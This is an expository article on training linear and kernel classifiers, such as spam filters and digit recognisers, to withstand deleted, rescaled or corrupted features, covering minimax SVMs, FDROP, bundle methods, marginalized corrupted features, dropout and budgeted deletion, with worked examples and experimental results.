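# Training linear and kernel classifiers to withstand deleted and manipulated features

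## What does it mean to train a classifier against an adversary?

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or scanned digits into 3s and 8s. A computer fits the rule to labelled examples, and the standard theory assumes that later inputs will come from the same source as those examples. Robust classification drops that assumption. Since the early 2000s, researchers in machine learning and optimization have trained classifiers against an imagined adversary who can alter each input within stated limits after training. The adversary can delete, shift or rescale some of the measurements, for example, and may represent a spammer or a broken sensor.

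For linear classifiers and kernel classifiers, which use similarity functions to draw curved boundaries with a linear method, a formula or a small optimization problem often gives the adversary's most damaging change exactly. Training then remains a convex problem, so an algorithm cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Researchers later trained neural networks on the same principle, but that training has no such guarantee.

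### Scores, margins and losses

A linear classifier takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, the features of the input. In a spam filter, feature $j$ might be 1 if a certain word occurs in the message and 0 otherwise. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight $w_j$, adds the products and predicts the class $+1$ if the total $w \cdot x$ is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. Many versions also add a constant, the bias. The formulas below leave it out because it can be treated as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1 and that the adversary cannot change.

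Let $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$, be the correct label. The contribution of feature $j$ is $y\,w_j x_j$, the amount by which it moves the score towards the correct label. The margin is the sum of all contributions, and the classifier is correct when the margin is positive. For example, suppose the weights are $w = (3, -4)$ and the input $x = (2, 1)$ has label $+1$. The contributions are 6 and $-4$, so the margin is 2 and the classifier is correct, even though the second feature moves the score towards the wrong label.

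Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski explain in *Robust Optimization* (2009) that finding the weights that make the fewest mistakes on the training examples is computationally intractable. Classifiers are therefore usually trained to minimize a smoother substitute for the number of errors. The hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - \text{margin})$, is zero when the margin is at least 1 and increases linearly as the margin falls below 1. Its total is never less than the number of errors. The logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-\text{margin}})$, is a common alternative. Both losses are convex, and neither increases when the margin does.

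A support vector machine (SVM) is the classifier that minimizes

$$\tfrac12 \|w\|_2^2 + C \sum_i \max(0,\ 1 - y_i\, w \cdot x_i),$$

where $\|w\|_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the weight vector, $i$ runs over the training examples and the constant $C$ sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is regularization, a penalty on the size of the weights. It discourages the classifier from leaning on a few features that happen to separate a small training set. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, grant that it spreads weight more evenly but object that it is generic: the penalty is the same whichever features are likely to fail.

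### A game against a spammer

Features can fail even when no one is attacking the classifier. Globerson and Roweis give the example of the word "hurricane", which may mark spam very reliably in the month the training data comes from and be absent from spam a few months later. Camera pixels and sensor network nodes also die. Spammers, however, react to the filter itself by padding messages with innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with stray punctuation.

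Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modeled this contest as a formal game, which to their knowledge nobody had studied systematically before. The classifier gains or loses by each decision, and measuring a feature may have a cost. The spammer gains when a spam message gets through but incurs a cost for every feature changed, so it is sometimes rational to give up on a message. The classifier is naive Bayes rather than an SVM. It estimates from word counts how strongly each word points to spam and adds up the evidence. The spammer must find the lowest-cost set of changes that pushes the total below the threshold. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard in principle, though dynamic programming solves it to any desired precision. The filter then accounts for the spammer's strategy by adding up, for each incoming message, the probabilities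 of all the original spam messages that a rational spammer would have disguised as that message.

On a corpus of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages, Dalvi and colleagues let a simulated spammer add up to 20 words to each spam message. A plain naive Bayes filter missed 94 spam messages before the words were added and all 481 afterward. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 of the altered messages and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the plain filter missed 408 spam messages and the adversary-aware filter missed 164.

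Those are large gains, but the simulated spammer did exactly what the filter expected and knew all of its parameters. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call that assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. The new filter is also the best answer to an attack on the old filter, so its success is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attack on itself. When Dalvi and colleagues simulated repeated rounds of word-adding, the two sides never settled on fixed strategies. Innocent words that spammers used in one round became suspicious, spammers dropped them, the words became innocent again, and the filter's performance swung between two values. Computing an equilibrium directly is impractical because the number of possible strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of features.

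### Uncertainty sets and minimax training

A simpler game avoids the cycle. The designer fixes the weights first, and the adversary, who sees them, then picks the worst change from a fixed list of permitted ones. This game has no costs, only a limit on what the adversary may do. The list is called the uncertainty set, a term from robust optimization, which is a branch of operations research that looks for decisions that remain valid for all data values in a given set.

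The field grew out of the observation that small errors in the data of an ordinary optimization problem can make its solution violate the constraints badly. In one standard test problem with 1,000 variables, Ben-Tal and colleagues supposed that the coefficients of a single constraint were accurate only to 0.1 per cent. In the worst case, the supposedly optimal solution then violated that constraint by 450 per cent of its right-hand side. A probabilistic model of the errors would be less pessimistic, but they argue that the distribution is rarely known and that estimating it in many dimensions takes an unrealistic amount of data. Globerson and Roweis do not model deletions as random for a similar reason.

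Planning for the worst case need not make decisions overly cautious, judging by a small experiment in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2008), which chose portfolios of ten assets using 300 months of returns. For two of the three robust formulations, the risk of losing money was within two or three percentage points of that of the exact probabilistic solution. The third, built on a different uncertainty set, was noticeably conservative. When the returns were randomly perturbed by up to 2 per cent, at least one robust portfolio beat the exact one in every comparison. How cautious a robust solution is therefore depends heavily on the uncertainty set. For a classifier, the extreme case is an adversary who may delete every feature, which leaves nothing to learn from.

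Applied to the SVM, the idea gives minimax training:

$$\min_w\ \tfrac12\|w\|_2^2 + C\sum_i\ \max_{\delta_i \in \mathcal U_i}\ \max\bigl(0,\ 1 - y_i\, w\cdot(x_i + \delta_i)\bigr).$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change to example $i$ and $\mathcal U_i$ is its uncertainty set. The maximum over $\delta_i$, called the inner maximization, is the adversary's part of the problem. Solving the problem directly looks hard, because every trial value of $w$ requires a search over infinitely many altered inputs.

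### The worst-case margin

For a linear score the search collapses. The loss never rises with the margin, so the change that does the most damage is the one that makes the margin smallest, whichever of the usual losses one trains with. And the margin of the altered input splits in two:

$$\min_{\delta\in\mathcal U}\ y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)\;=\;y\,w\cdot x\;-\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal U}\,\bigl(-y\,w\cdot\delta\bigr).$$

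The worst-case margin is the ordinary margin minus a term that depends on the weights and the uncertainty set but not on $x$. The term can also depend on the label $y$, but not if the set is symmetric, meaning that $-\delta$ is allowed whenever $\delta$ is. Most of the exact methods for linear classifiers start from this identity and differ in the uncertainty set they use.

The most common set is a norm ball, which contains all changes of size at most $\varepsilon$ in some norm $\|\cdot\|$. The term then equals $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, where $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) defines the dual norm as the largest value of $w\cdot\delta$ over all $\delta$ of size at most 1, which is the furthest a change of unit size can move the score. If $\varepsilon$ limits the movement of each feature separately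 (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), the adversary moves every feature by the full $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, and the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, the $\ell_1$ norm. If $\varepsilon$ limits the total movement over all features (the $\ell_1$ norm), the adversary does the most harm by putting all the movement into the feature with the largest absolute weight. The Euclidean norm $\ell_2$ is its own dual.

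For the example above, with $w=(3,-4)$, $x=(2,1)$, an ordinary margin of 2 and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the arithmetic is short.

| Limit on the change | Worst altered input | Term subtracted | Worst-case margin | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none allowed | (2, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| total movement ($\ell_1$) | (2, 1.3) | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Euclidean length ($\ell_2$) | (1.82, 1.24) | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
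| each feature separately ($\ell_\infty$) | (1.7, 1.3) | 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

Only the last adversary can force a mistake. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) uses Hölder's inequality to derive the same term for any convex, decreasing loss, and Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, start from the same identity with the logistic loss. The term grows with the weights, so it resembles a regularization penalty, but it is inside each example's loss.

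The term varies between inputs when the uncertainty set does. Ben-Tal and colleagues consider measurements that each have their own error range. The term is then the sum of the absolute weights, each multiplied by that feature's range in that input. If the first feature in the example were accurate to 0.1 and the second only to 0.5, the adversary could reduce the margin by 0.1 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.3, enough to cause an error. The adversary in Globerson and Roweis's FDROP method deletes features. Its effect depends on the input even more directly, because deleting a feature removes exactly that feature's contribution. Deleting the first feature in the example lowers the margin by 6, to −4.

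### Why training stays convex

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. This helps training because any local minimum of a convex function is also a global one. If a better point existed elsewhere, a small step towards it would already lower the value.

For any fixed change $\delta$, the hinge loss on the altered input is the larger of zero and an affine function of $w$, so it is convex in $w$. The worst-case loss at each $w$ is the maximum of these functions over all permitted $\delta$. *Convex functions*, a set of Stanford University lecture slides, includes the general rule that such a maximum is convex, even over infinitely many functions. This holds because, at any point between two weight vectors, the function that is highest there lies on or below its own chord, which lies on or below the chord of the maximum. Summing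 the worst-case losses over the examples and adding the regularization penalty keeps the objective convex.

That argument holds for any uncertainty set, such as a ball or a finite list of deletions, but it doesn't provide a way to compute the maximum. Bertsimas and colleagues note that the robust version of an arbitrary convex problem is in general intractable. Training is tractable here because the score is linear, so for most sets of practical interest the maximum has a formula or reduces to a small linear program.

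The worst-case loss has kinks where one worst change gives way to another, and it has no gradient at a kink. Training can use a subgradient instead, which is the slope of any straight-line function that touches the loss at the current weights and lies nowhere above it. To find a subgradient of a maximum, one can pick any function that attains it and use that function's slope, a rule Boyd states in *Subgradients*. For the worst-case loss, this means finding the worst-case input and computing the ordinary subgradient there as if that input were the real data, without tracking how the adversary's choice shifts as the weights change. In the example with the $\ell_\infty$ adversary, the worst input is $(1.7, 1.3)$, so the subgradient of the hinge loss is $(-1.7, -1.3)$. Differentiating the closed formula $1 - w\cdot x + 0.3\,\|w\|_1$ gives the same vector.

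This gives a very simple algorithm that attacks each example, takes a step and repeats. It can be slow because a step against a subgradient does not always reduce the loss. Feng and Paudice prove that for gradient descent with a constant step size on the $\ell_\infty$ logistic problem, no single rate of convergence holds for all datasets. For any number of steps, there are datasets on which the loss is still a fixed distance from its optimum after that many steps, and on which it increases infinitely often as the descent continues. Ribeiro and colleagues avoid the kinks in the loss by moving the norm into a constraint. They require an extra variable to be at least as large as the adversary's term and minimize a smooth function under that constraint. The guaranteed error after $k$ steps then shrinks like $1/k$ instead of $1/\sqrt{k}$.

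### Turning the adversary's maximum into a minimum

Instead of training the classifier step by step, one can give the whole problem to a standard solver. Solvers accept only a finite list of constraints, but requiring the loss to cover every permitted change creates infinitely many. Linear programming duality replaces them with a finite set.

A linear program maximizes or minimizes a linear function under linear constraints. Every maximization of this kind has a dual, which is a minimization, and when the first has a solution the two have the same optimal value. For instance, the $\ell_\infty$ adversary in the example maximizes $-3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2$ with each $\delta_j$ between $-0.3$ and $0.3$. The dual assigns each feature $j$ two nonnegative weights, $p_j$ for the upper limit on $\delta_j$ and $q_j$ for the lower limit, so that $p_j - q_j$ equals the coefficient of $\delta_j$: $-3$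 for the first feature and $4$ for the second. With any such weights, the adversary can gain at most $0.3\,(p_1+q_1+p_2+q_2)$. This bound is smallest when $q_1 = 3$, $p_2 = 4$ and the other weights are zero, which gives $0.3 \times 7 = 2.1$, the damage in the table.

The dual of the adversary's problem is a minimization, so it can be merged with the training problem, and the solver chooses the weights and the dual variables together. Dual variables that are too large overstate the damage and therefore the loss, so minimizing the loss brings the damage estimate down to its true value wherever the loss depends on it. Without the dual, the problem would contain products of the unknown weights and the unknown changes, which a linear or quadratic solver cannot handle. The merged problem has only linear constraints. It is a quadratic program with the SVM's squared penalty and a linear program without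 it. If the adversary's changes are instead limited to a Euclidean ball, the result is a second-order cone program, a somewhat more general class whose constraints involve the length of a vector.

This scheme also covers an adversary who may alter at most a given number of entries. Such an adversary chooses a subset of entries, but Bertsimas and colleagues show that letting the adversary choose fractions of entries does not change the optimum. The adversary's problem is then linear and has a dual. Using the dual adds roughly one variable for every entry of every uncertain constraint.

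## How can a classifier survive the loss of its most useful features?

FDROP, the method of Globerson and Roweis, trains an SVM to withstand the loss of the features it relies on most. For every training example, an adversary who knows the weights sets $K$ features to zero, and the classifier must do well on the rest. Zero is a natural value for an absent word or a dead camera pixel. FDROP does not model applications where a failed feature takes a random value or is flagged as missing.

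### The K largest contributions

Two inputs with the same margin can differ greatly in how well they withstand deletion. Suppose four features contribute 1.5, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2 to the margin of input A, and 0.5 each to the margin of input B. Both margins are 2, so both inputs have zero ordinary hinge loss. An adversary then deletes two features from each.

| Input | Contributions | Margin before | Contributions deleted | Margin after | Hinge loss after |
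|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5, 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 | 2 | 1.5 and 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | any two | 1.0 | 0 |

Input A ends up close to the decision boundary because it lost a feature that supplied three quarters of its margin. Training can reduce such a drop in margin only by giving more weight to other features that favor the same class, if there are any.

In symbols, let $c_j = y\,w_j x_j$ be the contribution of feature $j$, and let $a_j$ be 1 if the adversary deletes feature $j$ and 0 otherwise. The worst-case hinge loss of the example is

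$$h_{wc}(w) = \max_{a}\ \max\Bigl(0,\ 1-\sum_j (1-a_j)\,c_j\Bigr), \qquad a_j\in\{0,1\},\quad \sum_j a_j = K.$$

The adversary does the most damage by deleting the $K$ features with the largest contributions. If $s$ is the sum of those contributions, the loss is $\max(0,\ 1 - y\,w\cdot x + s)$. FDROP minimizes the usual penalty $\tfrac12\|w\|_2^2$ plus $C$ times the sum of these losses.

For fixed weights, finding $s$ only requires picking out the $K$ largest of $d$ numbers. Training is harder because the solver must choose the weights at the same time, and the ranking of the contributions changes with them. Writing a separate constraint for every possible deletion is impractical, because there are about $10^{79}$ ways to delete 50 pixels from a 784-pixel image.

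### From a search to a quadratic program

Globerson and Roweis first let the adversary delete fractions of features, so each $a_j$ can be any number between 0 and 1 while the total stays $K$. This doesn't help the adversary, because the damage $\sum_j a_j c_j$ is linear in $a$ and so reaches its maximum at some corner of the permitted region, and every corner consists of zeros and ones. A point with two fractional entries can't be a corner, because it lies midway between the two permitted points reached by moving the same small amount of weight from either entry to the other. A point can't have just one fractional entry, because the total is a whole number.

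Duality then removes the products of unknown deletions and unknown weights. Take any number $z$ as a threshold. Because the deletions add up to $K$,

$$\sum_j a_j c_j \;=\; Kz + \sum_j a_j\,(c_j - z)\;\le\; Kz + \sum_j \max(0,\ c_j - z).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $a$, so it bounds the damage of every permitted deletion. The bound is exact when $z$ lies between the $K$-th and $(K+1)$-th largest contributions, because only the deleted features then exceed the threshold. The damage $s$ is therefore the minimum of the bound over $z$.

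For input A with $K=2$, the damage should be $1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9$. With a threshold of $z = 0.4$, only the first contribution exceeds the threshold, by 1.1, and the bound is $2\times0.4 + 1.1 = 1.9$. With $z=0.3$, the excesses are 1.2 and 0.1, and the bound is again 1.9. A threshold of 1 gives 2.5 and a threshold of 0 gives 2.2, so both overstate the damage.

The last step gives every training example $i$ its own threshold $z_i$ and its own excesses $v_{ij}$ and hands everything to the solver:

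$$\begin{aligned}
\min\quad & \tfrac12\|w\|_2^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \xi_i \ge 1 - y_i\,w\cdot x_i + K z_i + \sum_j v_{ij}, \qquad \xi_i\ge 0,\\
& v_{ij} \ge y_i w_j x_{ij} - z_i,\qquad v_{ij}\ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\xi_i$ is the loss of example $i$. The drawback of this quadratic program is its size, because it has one excess for every feature of every example. With $n$ examples it has $O(nd)$ variables, compared with $n+d$ for an ordinary SVM. For 100 images of 784 pixels, that is about 79,000 variables instead of 884. Each constraint involves at most about $d$ variables, and this sparsity keeps the problem practical to solve when $n$ and $d$ are around a thousand.

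Globerson and Roweis describe $K$ as the maximum number of features the adversary may delete, but their formula makes the adversary delete exactly $K$. The two rules differ only if fewer than $K$ contributions are zero or positive, because the adversary must then delete features with negative contributions. With $K=4$, the adversary has to delete all of input A, which leaves a margin of 0. If the adversary could stop at three deletions, the −0.2 would remain and cause an error. Allowing "up to $K$" deletions adds the constraint $z_i \ge 0$ to the dual. For input A and $K=4$, the unconstrained bound reaches its minimum of 2.0 at $z=-0.2$, while the constrained one reaches its minimum at $z=0$, where it equals 2.2, the sum of the three positive contributions. Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, state the adversary's budget as an upper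 limit, and the matching variable in their linear program must be nonnegative. The difference rarely matters for text, because a message contains few of the words in the vocabulary and the adversary can use surplus deletions on absent words.

The dual of the whole training problem shows what the trained weights are made of. An ordinary SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of training examples. In FDROP it is

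$$w=\sum_i \beta_i\, y_i\; x_i\circ(1-\lambda_i),\qquad 0\le\beta_i\le C,\quad 0\le\lambda_{ij}\le1,\quad \sum_j\lambda_{ij}=K,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The weights are a sum of partly deleted examples. The entries of $\lambda_i$ can be fractions when several contributions tie at the adversary's cut-off, as they do in input B. These partly deleted vectors are also why FDROP does not extend directly to kernels, which need inner products between the original inputs.

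### Deleting the same features everywhere

A broken sensor affects every input, so Globerson and Roweis also consider an adversary who deletes the same $K$ features from all examples. This adversary is weaker than the FDROP adversary, who can choose a different set for each example. The training problem is still convex in the weights, but it is harder to solve.

If the adversary can delete different features from each example, it only has to make each margin as small as possible. If it must delete the same features from every example, it has to maximize the sum of the hinge losses, and an example adds nothing to that sum while its margin is at least 1. Suppose three features contribute 3, 0 and 3 to one example's margin and 0, 1 and 0 to another's, and the adversary may delete one. Deleting the first or third leaves margins of 3 and 1, with no loss. Deleting the second reduces the second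 example's margin to 0 and raises its loss to 1, so the most damaging deletion is the feature that contributes least in total.

Fractional deletions still wouldn't help the adversary here. But the objective is now convex in the deletions, and maximizing a convex function is generally hard, so a linear program can't replace the adversary's maximization. The remaining option is to try every subset of $K$ features, which works only for small $K$. Globerson and Roweis found that $K$ often had to be at least 10, and a spam filter with 57 features has about 43 billion subsets of 10 features.

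Shared deletion resembles feature selection in reverse, since selection looks for one set of features to keep. Selection is harder, however, because the learner chooses both the weights and the subset to minimize the loss, and the minimum of several convex functions, one for each subset, is generally not convex. As a shortcut for selection, Globerson and Roweis suggest counting which features FDROP deletes most often. In their initial evaluations, this performed about as well as InfoGain, an established feature selection method.

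### Solving large problems with a bundle method

The quadratic program becomes unusable on realistic text data because a standard interior-point solver needs memory that grows with the square of $nd$ and time per iteration that grows with the cube. Globerson and Roweis, with Choon Hui Teo and Alex Smola, describe in a chapter of *Dataset Shift* (Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008) a replacement that drops the extra variables and optimizes only the weights.

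The total worst-case loss $R(w)$ is convex, so the tangent plane at any weight vector lies on or below it everywhere. The slope of this plane is a subgradient. To find it, the method deletes the $K$ features with the largest contributions from each example, discards the examples whose loss is then zero, and adds up $-y_i$ times the feature vector that remains for each of the others.

Each iteration computes one tangent plane and adds it to a collection. The maximum of these planes and zero is a piecewise linear lower bound on $R$, which rises with each added plane. The method then minimizes $\tfrac12\|w\|_2^2$ plus $C$ times this bound, a quadratic program with one constraint per plane, and uses the solution as the next weight vector.

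Unlike plain subgradient descent, which uses only the latest slope, the bundle method gives a bound on how far the current objective value is from the optimum. The minimum of the floor problem is at most the true minimum, and the FDROP objective at the current weights is at least the true minimum, so the remaining error is no larger than the gap between the two. The number of iterations needed to reach a gap of $\varepsilon$ grows at most like $1/\varepsilon$, and in practice a few hundred were enough. Time and memory per iteration grow linearly with $nd$, and there is no step size to tune.

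### What the experiments found

The first experiment was designed to suit the method. Each input had 20 features, and a logistic rule gave the first a weight of 5 and each of the others a weight of −2. The experimenters deleted the first feature from the test data with a probability they raised from 0 to 1. The SVM's error rose with that probability, while FDROP's error with $K=1$ stayed roughly constant. During training, the adversary had deleted the first feature from every positive example that contained it. FDROP had therefore prepared for the same failure that the test introduced, so the result shows little more than that the method works.

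Globerson and Roweis ran a stronger test on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They used the twelve pairs of digits on which an SVM had more than 5 per cent error, such as 4 and 9 or 3 and 5. They trained on 50 images of each digit, tested on 300 images with 0 to 150 pixels deleted, and repeated this with 20 random subsets of the data. FDROP's error rose less than the SVM's as they deleted more pixels.

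When the adversary deleted 50 pixels during training, it removed the strokes that distinguish an eight from a five, or a nine from a seven, so that the damaged digit looked like the other one.

Training assumed the worst case, but the tests deleted pixels at random. The results therefore show whether preparing for the worst case also helps against random deletion, which is much milder. They do not test the guarantee that FDROP optimizes. If 50 of 784 pixels are deleted at random, any particular set of 25 loses fewer than two on average. For the pair 4 and 7 with 50 deleted pixels, the error was lowest at $K=25$. Across all the tests, the best $K$ grew with the number of deleted pixels but stayed well below that number when many were deleted.

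Globerson and Roweis tested spam filtering on SpamBase, a public set of 4,601 emails described by 57 terms, and on 5,000 emails with 185 terms from one author's mailbox. They again trained on 50 examples. On SpamBase, FDROP beat the SVM even when no feature was missing from the test data. They attribute this to the data changing over time or to the SVM overfitting on so few examples. On the private mailbox, FDROP did better than the SVM with up to about 20 terms deleted. With more deletions, both methods did no better than assigning every message to the more common class.

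The best evidence comes from the ECML 2006 Discovery Challenge, a public spam-filtering competition, because its training and test data differed without anyone deleting features. The 4,000 training emails came from one inbox and the 7,500 test emails from three others. With a vocabulary of 206,908 words, the quadratic program would have needed about 828 million excess variables, so the *Dataset Shift* chapter used the bundle method instead. The chapter selected $K=14$ on a separate tuning set.

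| Method | Accuracy | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 77.20% | 90.02% |
| FDROP, $K=14$ | 86.63% | 94.03% |

The area under the ROC curve is the probability that the filter ranks a random spam message above a random legitimate one. FDROP made roughly 1,000 mistakes on the test emails, and the SVM made about 1,700.

That is a large gain on a real shift, but it does not show that words had disappeared in the way the adversary removes them, or that planning for the worst case caused the gain. The only other method in the comparison was a linear SVM, so another way of keeping the classifier from relying on a few words might have done as well. FSCALE, a later variant whose adversary rescales features instead of deleting them, did better than FDROP on the same task.

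### Is random deletion the fairer model?

In *Learning with Marginalized Corrupted Features*, van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2013) object that methods like FDROP guard against a case that is unlikely to occur in practice. They propose minimizing the average loss under random corruption instead. Adding many randomly corrupted copies of each example to the training set would approximate this average. Their method, marginalized corrupted features (MCF), directly computes the average that infinitely many copies would give.

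For some losses the average has a simple formula. Suppose each feature disappears independently with probability $q$, and the loss is $e^{-\text{margin}}$, the exponential loss. Since the margin is a sum of independent terms, the expected loss is a product with one factor for each feature:

$$\mathbb E\bigl[e^{-\text{margin}}\bigr]=\prod_j\bigl(q+(1-q)\,e^{-c_j}\bigr).$$

MCF can compute the expected squared loss exactly from the mean and variance of each damaged feature. The expected logistic loss has no exact formula, so MCF minimizes a convex upper bound on it.

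Random deletion also favors evenly spread contributions, but less strongly. If two of the four features in the earlier example vanish at random, the margin of input B is always 1. The margin of input A is 1.9, 1.8, 1.3, 0.7, 0.2 or 0.1, depending on the pair. The average is also 1, but three of the six outcomes cause a hinge loss, and the mean loss is 0.33. The adversary always deletes the pair that leaves a margin of 0.1, which gives a loss of 0.9.

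Van der Maaten and colleagues compared the approaches on MNIST, using all ten digits, 60,000 training images and random deletion of up to 90 per cent of the test pixels. At 50 per cent deletion, MCF cut the error of a classifier trained with logistic loss by 60 per cent. MCF with logistic loss had a lower error than FDROP at every deletion level, and FDROP improved only modestly on a plain SVM. They conclude that it is better to plan for the average case than for the worst case.

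That is good evidence about random deletion but little evidence about other kinds of damage, because the test deleted pixels in the way that MCF assumes and FDROP does not. The experiment did not include deletions aimed at the classifier's strongest features. The two methods also used different losses, so the deletion model may not account for the entire difference.

MCF also improved accuracy on data with nothing deleted. On Amazon product reviews it reduced test errors by up to 22 per cent, with the best results when about 80 per cent of the words were deleted in training. This affects how to interpret the ECML result, because training with missing words can evidently help a text classifier whether or not an adversary chooses them. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues, 2014), a longer account of the method, shows that under squared loss random deletion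 acts as a penalty that is heavier on features with larger average size. This partly answers Globerson and Roweis's complaint that the usual penalty is generic.

Random deletion is best known as dropout, a method for training neural networks. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) remove randomly chosen units, including hidden ones, at each training step. Removing 20 per cent of the inputs and half of the hidden units often worked best. They describe the work of Globerson and Roweis as an alternative in which an adversary chooses which units to remove, up to a maximum number set by the designer, instead of units being removed at random. They note that this earlier work did not cover models with hidden units.

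Randomly deleting features can also be the worst thing an adversary could do. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal*, prove that dropout on the inputs solves a minimax game for a family of models that includes linear and logistic regression. The adversary in this game multiplies each feature by an independent random factor that lies between zero and a fixed limit and must average 1. The loss is convex in each factor, so the most harmful noise puts all its probability on the two extremes. This noise is the same as dropout, which multiplies some features by zero and scales up the rest to make up for the missing ones.

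The adversary in FDROP is therefore stronger than the one in the dropout game. It sees each example and deletes the features that matter most for that example. The adversary in the dropout game must choose its noise without targeting particular examples, and the same noise is worst whatever the weights are. The dropout game's guarantee is also weaker, because it limits the average loss under such noise, not the loss on each damaged input.

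Van der Maaten and colleagues also object that worst-case methods are complex and computationally demanding. This objection applies to FDROP's quadratic program but much less to the bundle method, whose computation per iteration also grows linearly with the number of examples. For a general loss, the exact average is harder to compute than the worst case. Blanchet and colleagues point out that the average takes $2^d$ evaluations of the loss for each example, one for every subset of features, while the worst case takes a search for the $K$ largest contributions.

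Globerson and Roweis avoided random deletion because it might be the wrong model, and Dekel and colleagues give an example where it clearly would be. A medical diagnosis system may lack some test results because of technical faults or the limits of a patient's insurance. Nobody chose these gaps to cause errors, but they aren't independent random events either. A classifier that tolerates the worst deletions will tolerate these too, though it may be less accurate on them than one trained for the gaps that actually occur. If the frequencies of those gaps are known, as they might be for a set of sensors, MCF can use them.

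In the *Dataset Shift* chapter, Globerson and colleagues concede that the adversary can be too strong, for instance when no features go missing or when the training set is large enough that the classifier needs no extra protection. They therefore choose $K$ by validation, comparing the errors of several values on data held back from training. The candidates include $K=0$, which makes FDROP an ordinary SVM. The procedure selected smaller values when fewer features were missing.

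However, this reply weakens the original argument for the worst case. In the digit experiments, the held-back images had lost as many pixels as the test images, and van der Maaten and colleagues set up their comparison the same way. Such validation requires a sample of the future damage, whereas the worst case was appealing because it needed no model of the damage. A designer who has only clean data can still pick $K$ by validation, but the choice will reflect how much deletion helps on clean data.

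## What if features differ in importance or are corrupted instead of deleted?

FDROP assumes that every feature is equally easy to delete and that a deleted feature always becomes zero. But losing one medical test may matter far more than losing another, and a contaminated blood sample gives wrong readings instead of zeros. In 2008, Dekel and Shamir published a method for both cases, and a longer version with Xiao followed in 2009.

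### A budget of feature values

The designer assigns each feature $j$ a value $v_j \ge 0$ before training. For each input, the adversary may delete any set of features whose total value is at most $N$. Let $V$ be the total value of all features, so that at least $P = V - N$ remains after deletion. If every $v_j$ is 1, the adversary can delete at most $N$ features.

The loss also differs from FDROP's. If the surviving features $S$ have total value $V(S)$, the margin on them must be at least $V(S)/P$. The required margin is 1 when the adversary spends the whole budget and higher when it deletes less. If $N$ is half of $V$, for example, an untouched input needs a margin of 2. Training solves

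$$\begin{aligned}
\min\quad & \tfrac1n\sum_i \xi_i\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{j\in S} y_i w_j x_{ij}\ \ge\ \frac{V(S)}{P}-\xi_i \quad\text{for every } i \text{ and every permitted } S,\\
& \xi_i\ge 0,\qquad |w_j|\le B,
\end{aligned}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $B$ is a cap on the size of each weight. The bias is again left out. If any permitted deletion causes an error on example $i$, its loss $\xi_i$ is at least 1, so the average loss is never below the share of training examples that the adversary can cause to be misclassified.

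This linear program has exponentially many constraints, one per example for every permitted deletion. Fractional deletions and duality shrink it, as they did for FDROP. The constraints on the surviving sets then become

$$\xi_i \ge \sum_j \alpha_{ij} - P\lambda_i,\qquad \alpha_{ij}\ge \Bigl(\lambda_i+\frac1P\Bigr)v_j - y_i w_j x_{ij},\qquad \alpha_{ij},\lambda_i\ge0.$$

The variable $\lambda_i$ sets how much each feature should contribute per unit of value, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the amount by which feature $j$ falls short. With $d$ features, the program has on the order of $nd$ variables and constraints.

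The two programs have the same solution when every value is 0 or 1 and $N$ is a whole number. With other values, the adversary can sometimes cause a larger loss if it may delete part of a feature. Suppose three features have values 3, 3 and 2 and contributions 1.35, 1.05 and 0, and the budget is 4, so $P$ is also 4. The adversary can delete only one whole feature, and its best choice is the first. This leaves a margin of 1.05 where 5/4 is required, a loss of 0.2. If it could also delete a third of the second feature, the margin would be 0.7 where 1 is required, a loss of 0.3.

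The smaller program can therefore overstate the loss but never understate it. At most one feature per example needs to be fractional, and if the inputs have norm at most 1, that feature contributes at most $B$, so the optimal values of the two programs differ by at most $B$. Since the loss on a misclassified example is at least 1, this bound is informative only if $B$ is well below 1, which means that the classifier must rely on many features.

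### Why cap the largest weight?

Dekel and colleagues object that an $\ell_2$ penalty lets a classifier rely too heavily on whichever features contribute most in training. Suppose one feature always equals the label and ten others always equal a tenth of it. The weights with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm that reach a margin of 1 are 0.91 for the strong feature and 0.09 for each weak one. Deleting the strong feature leaves a margin of 0.09. If each weight is instead capped at $B$, the smallest $B$ that allows a margin of 1 is 0.5, and every weight must then equal 0.5. The weak features then supply half of the margin, so 0.5 remains after the same deletion. An $\ell_1$ penalty would put all the weight on the strong feature, so deleting it would leave a margin of 0.

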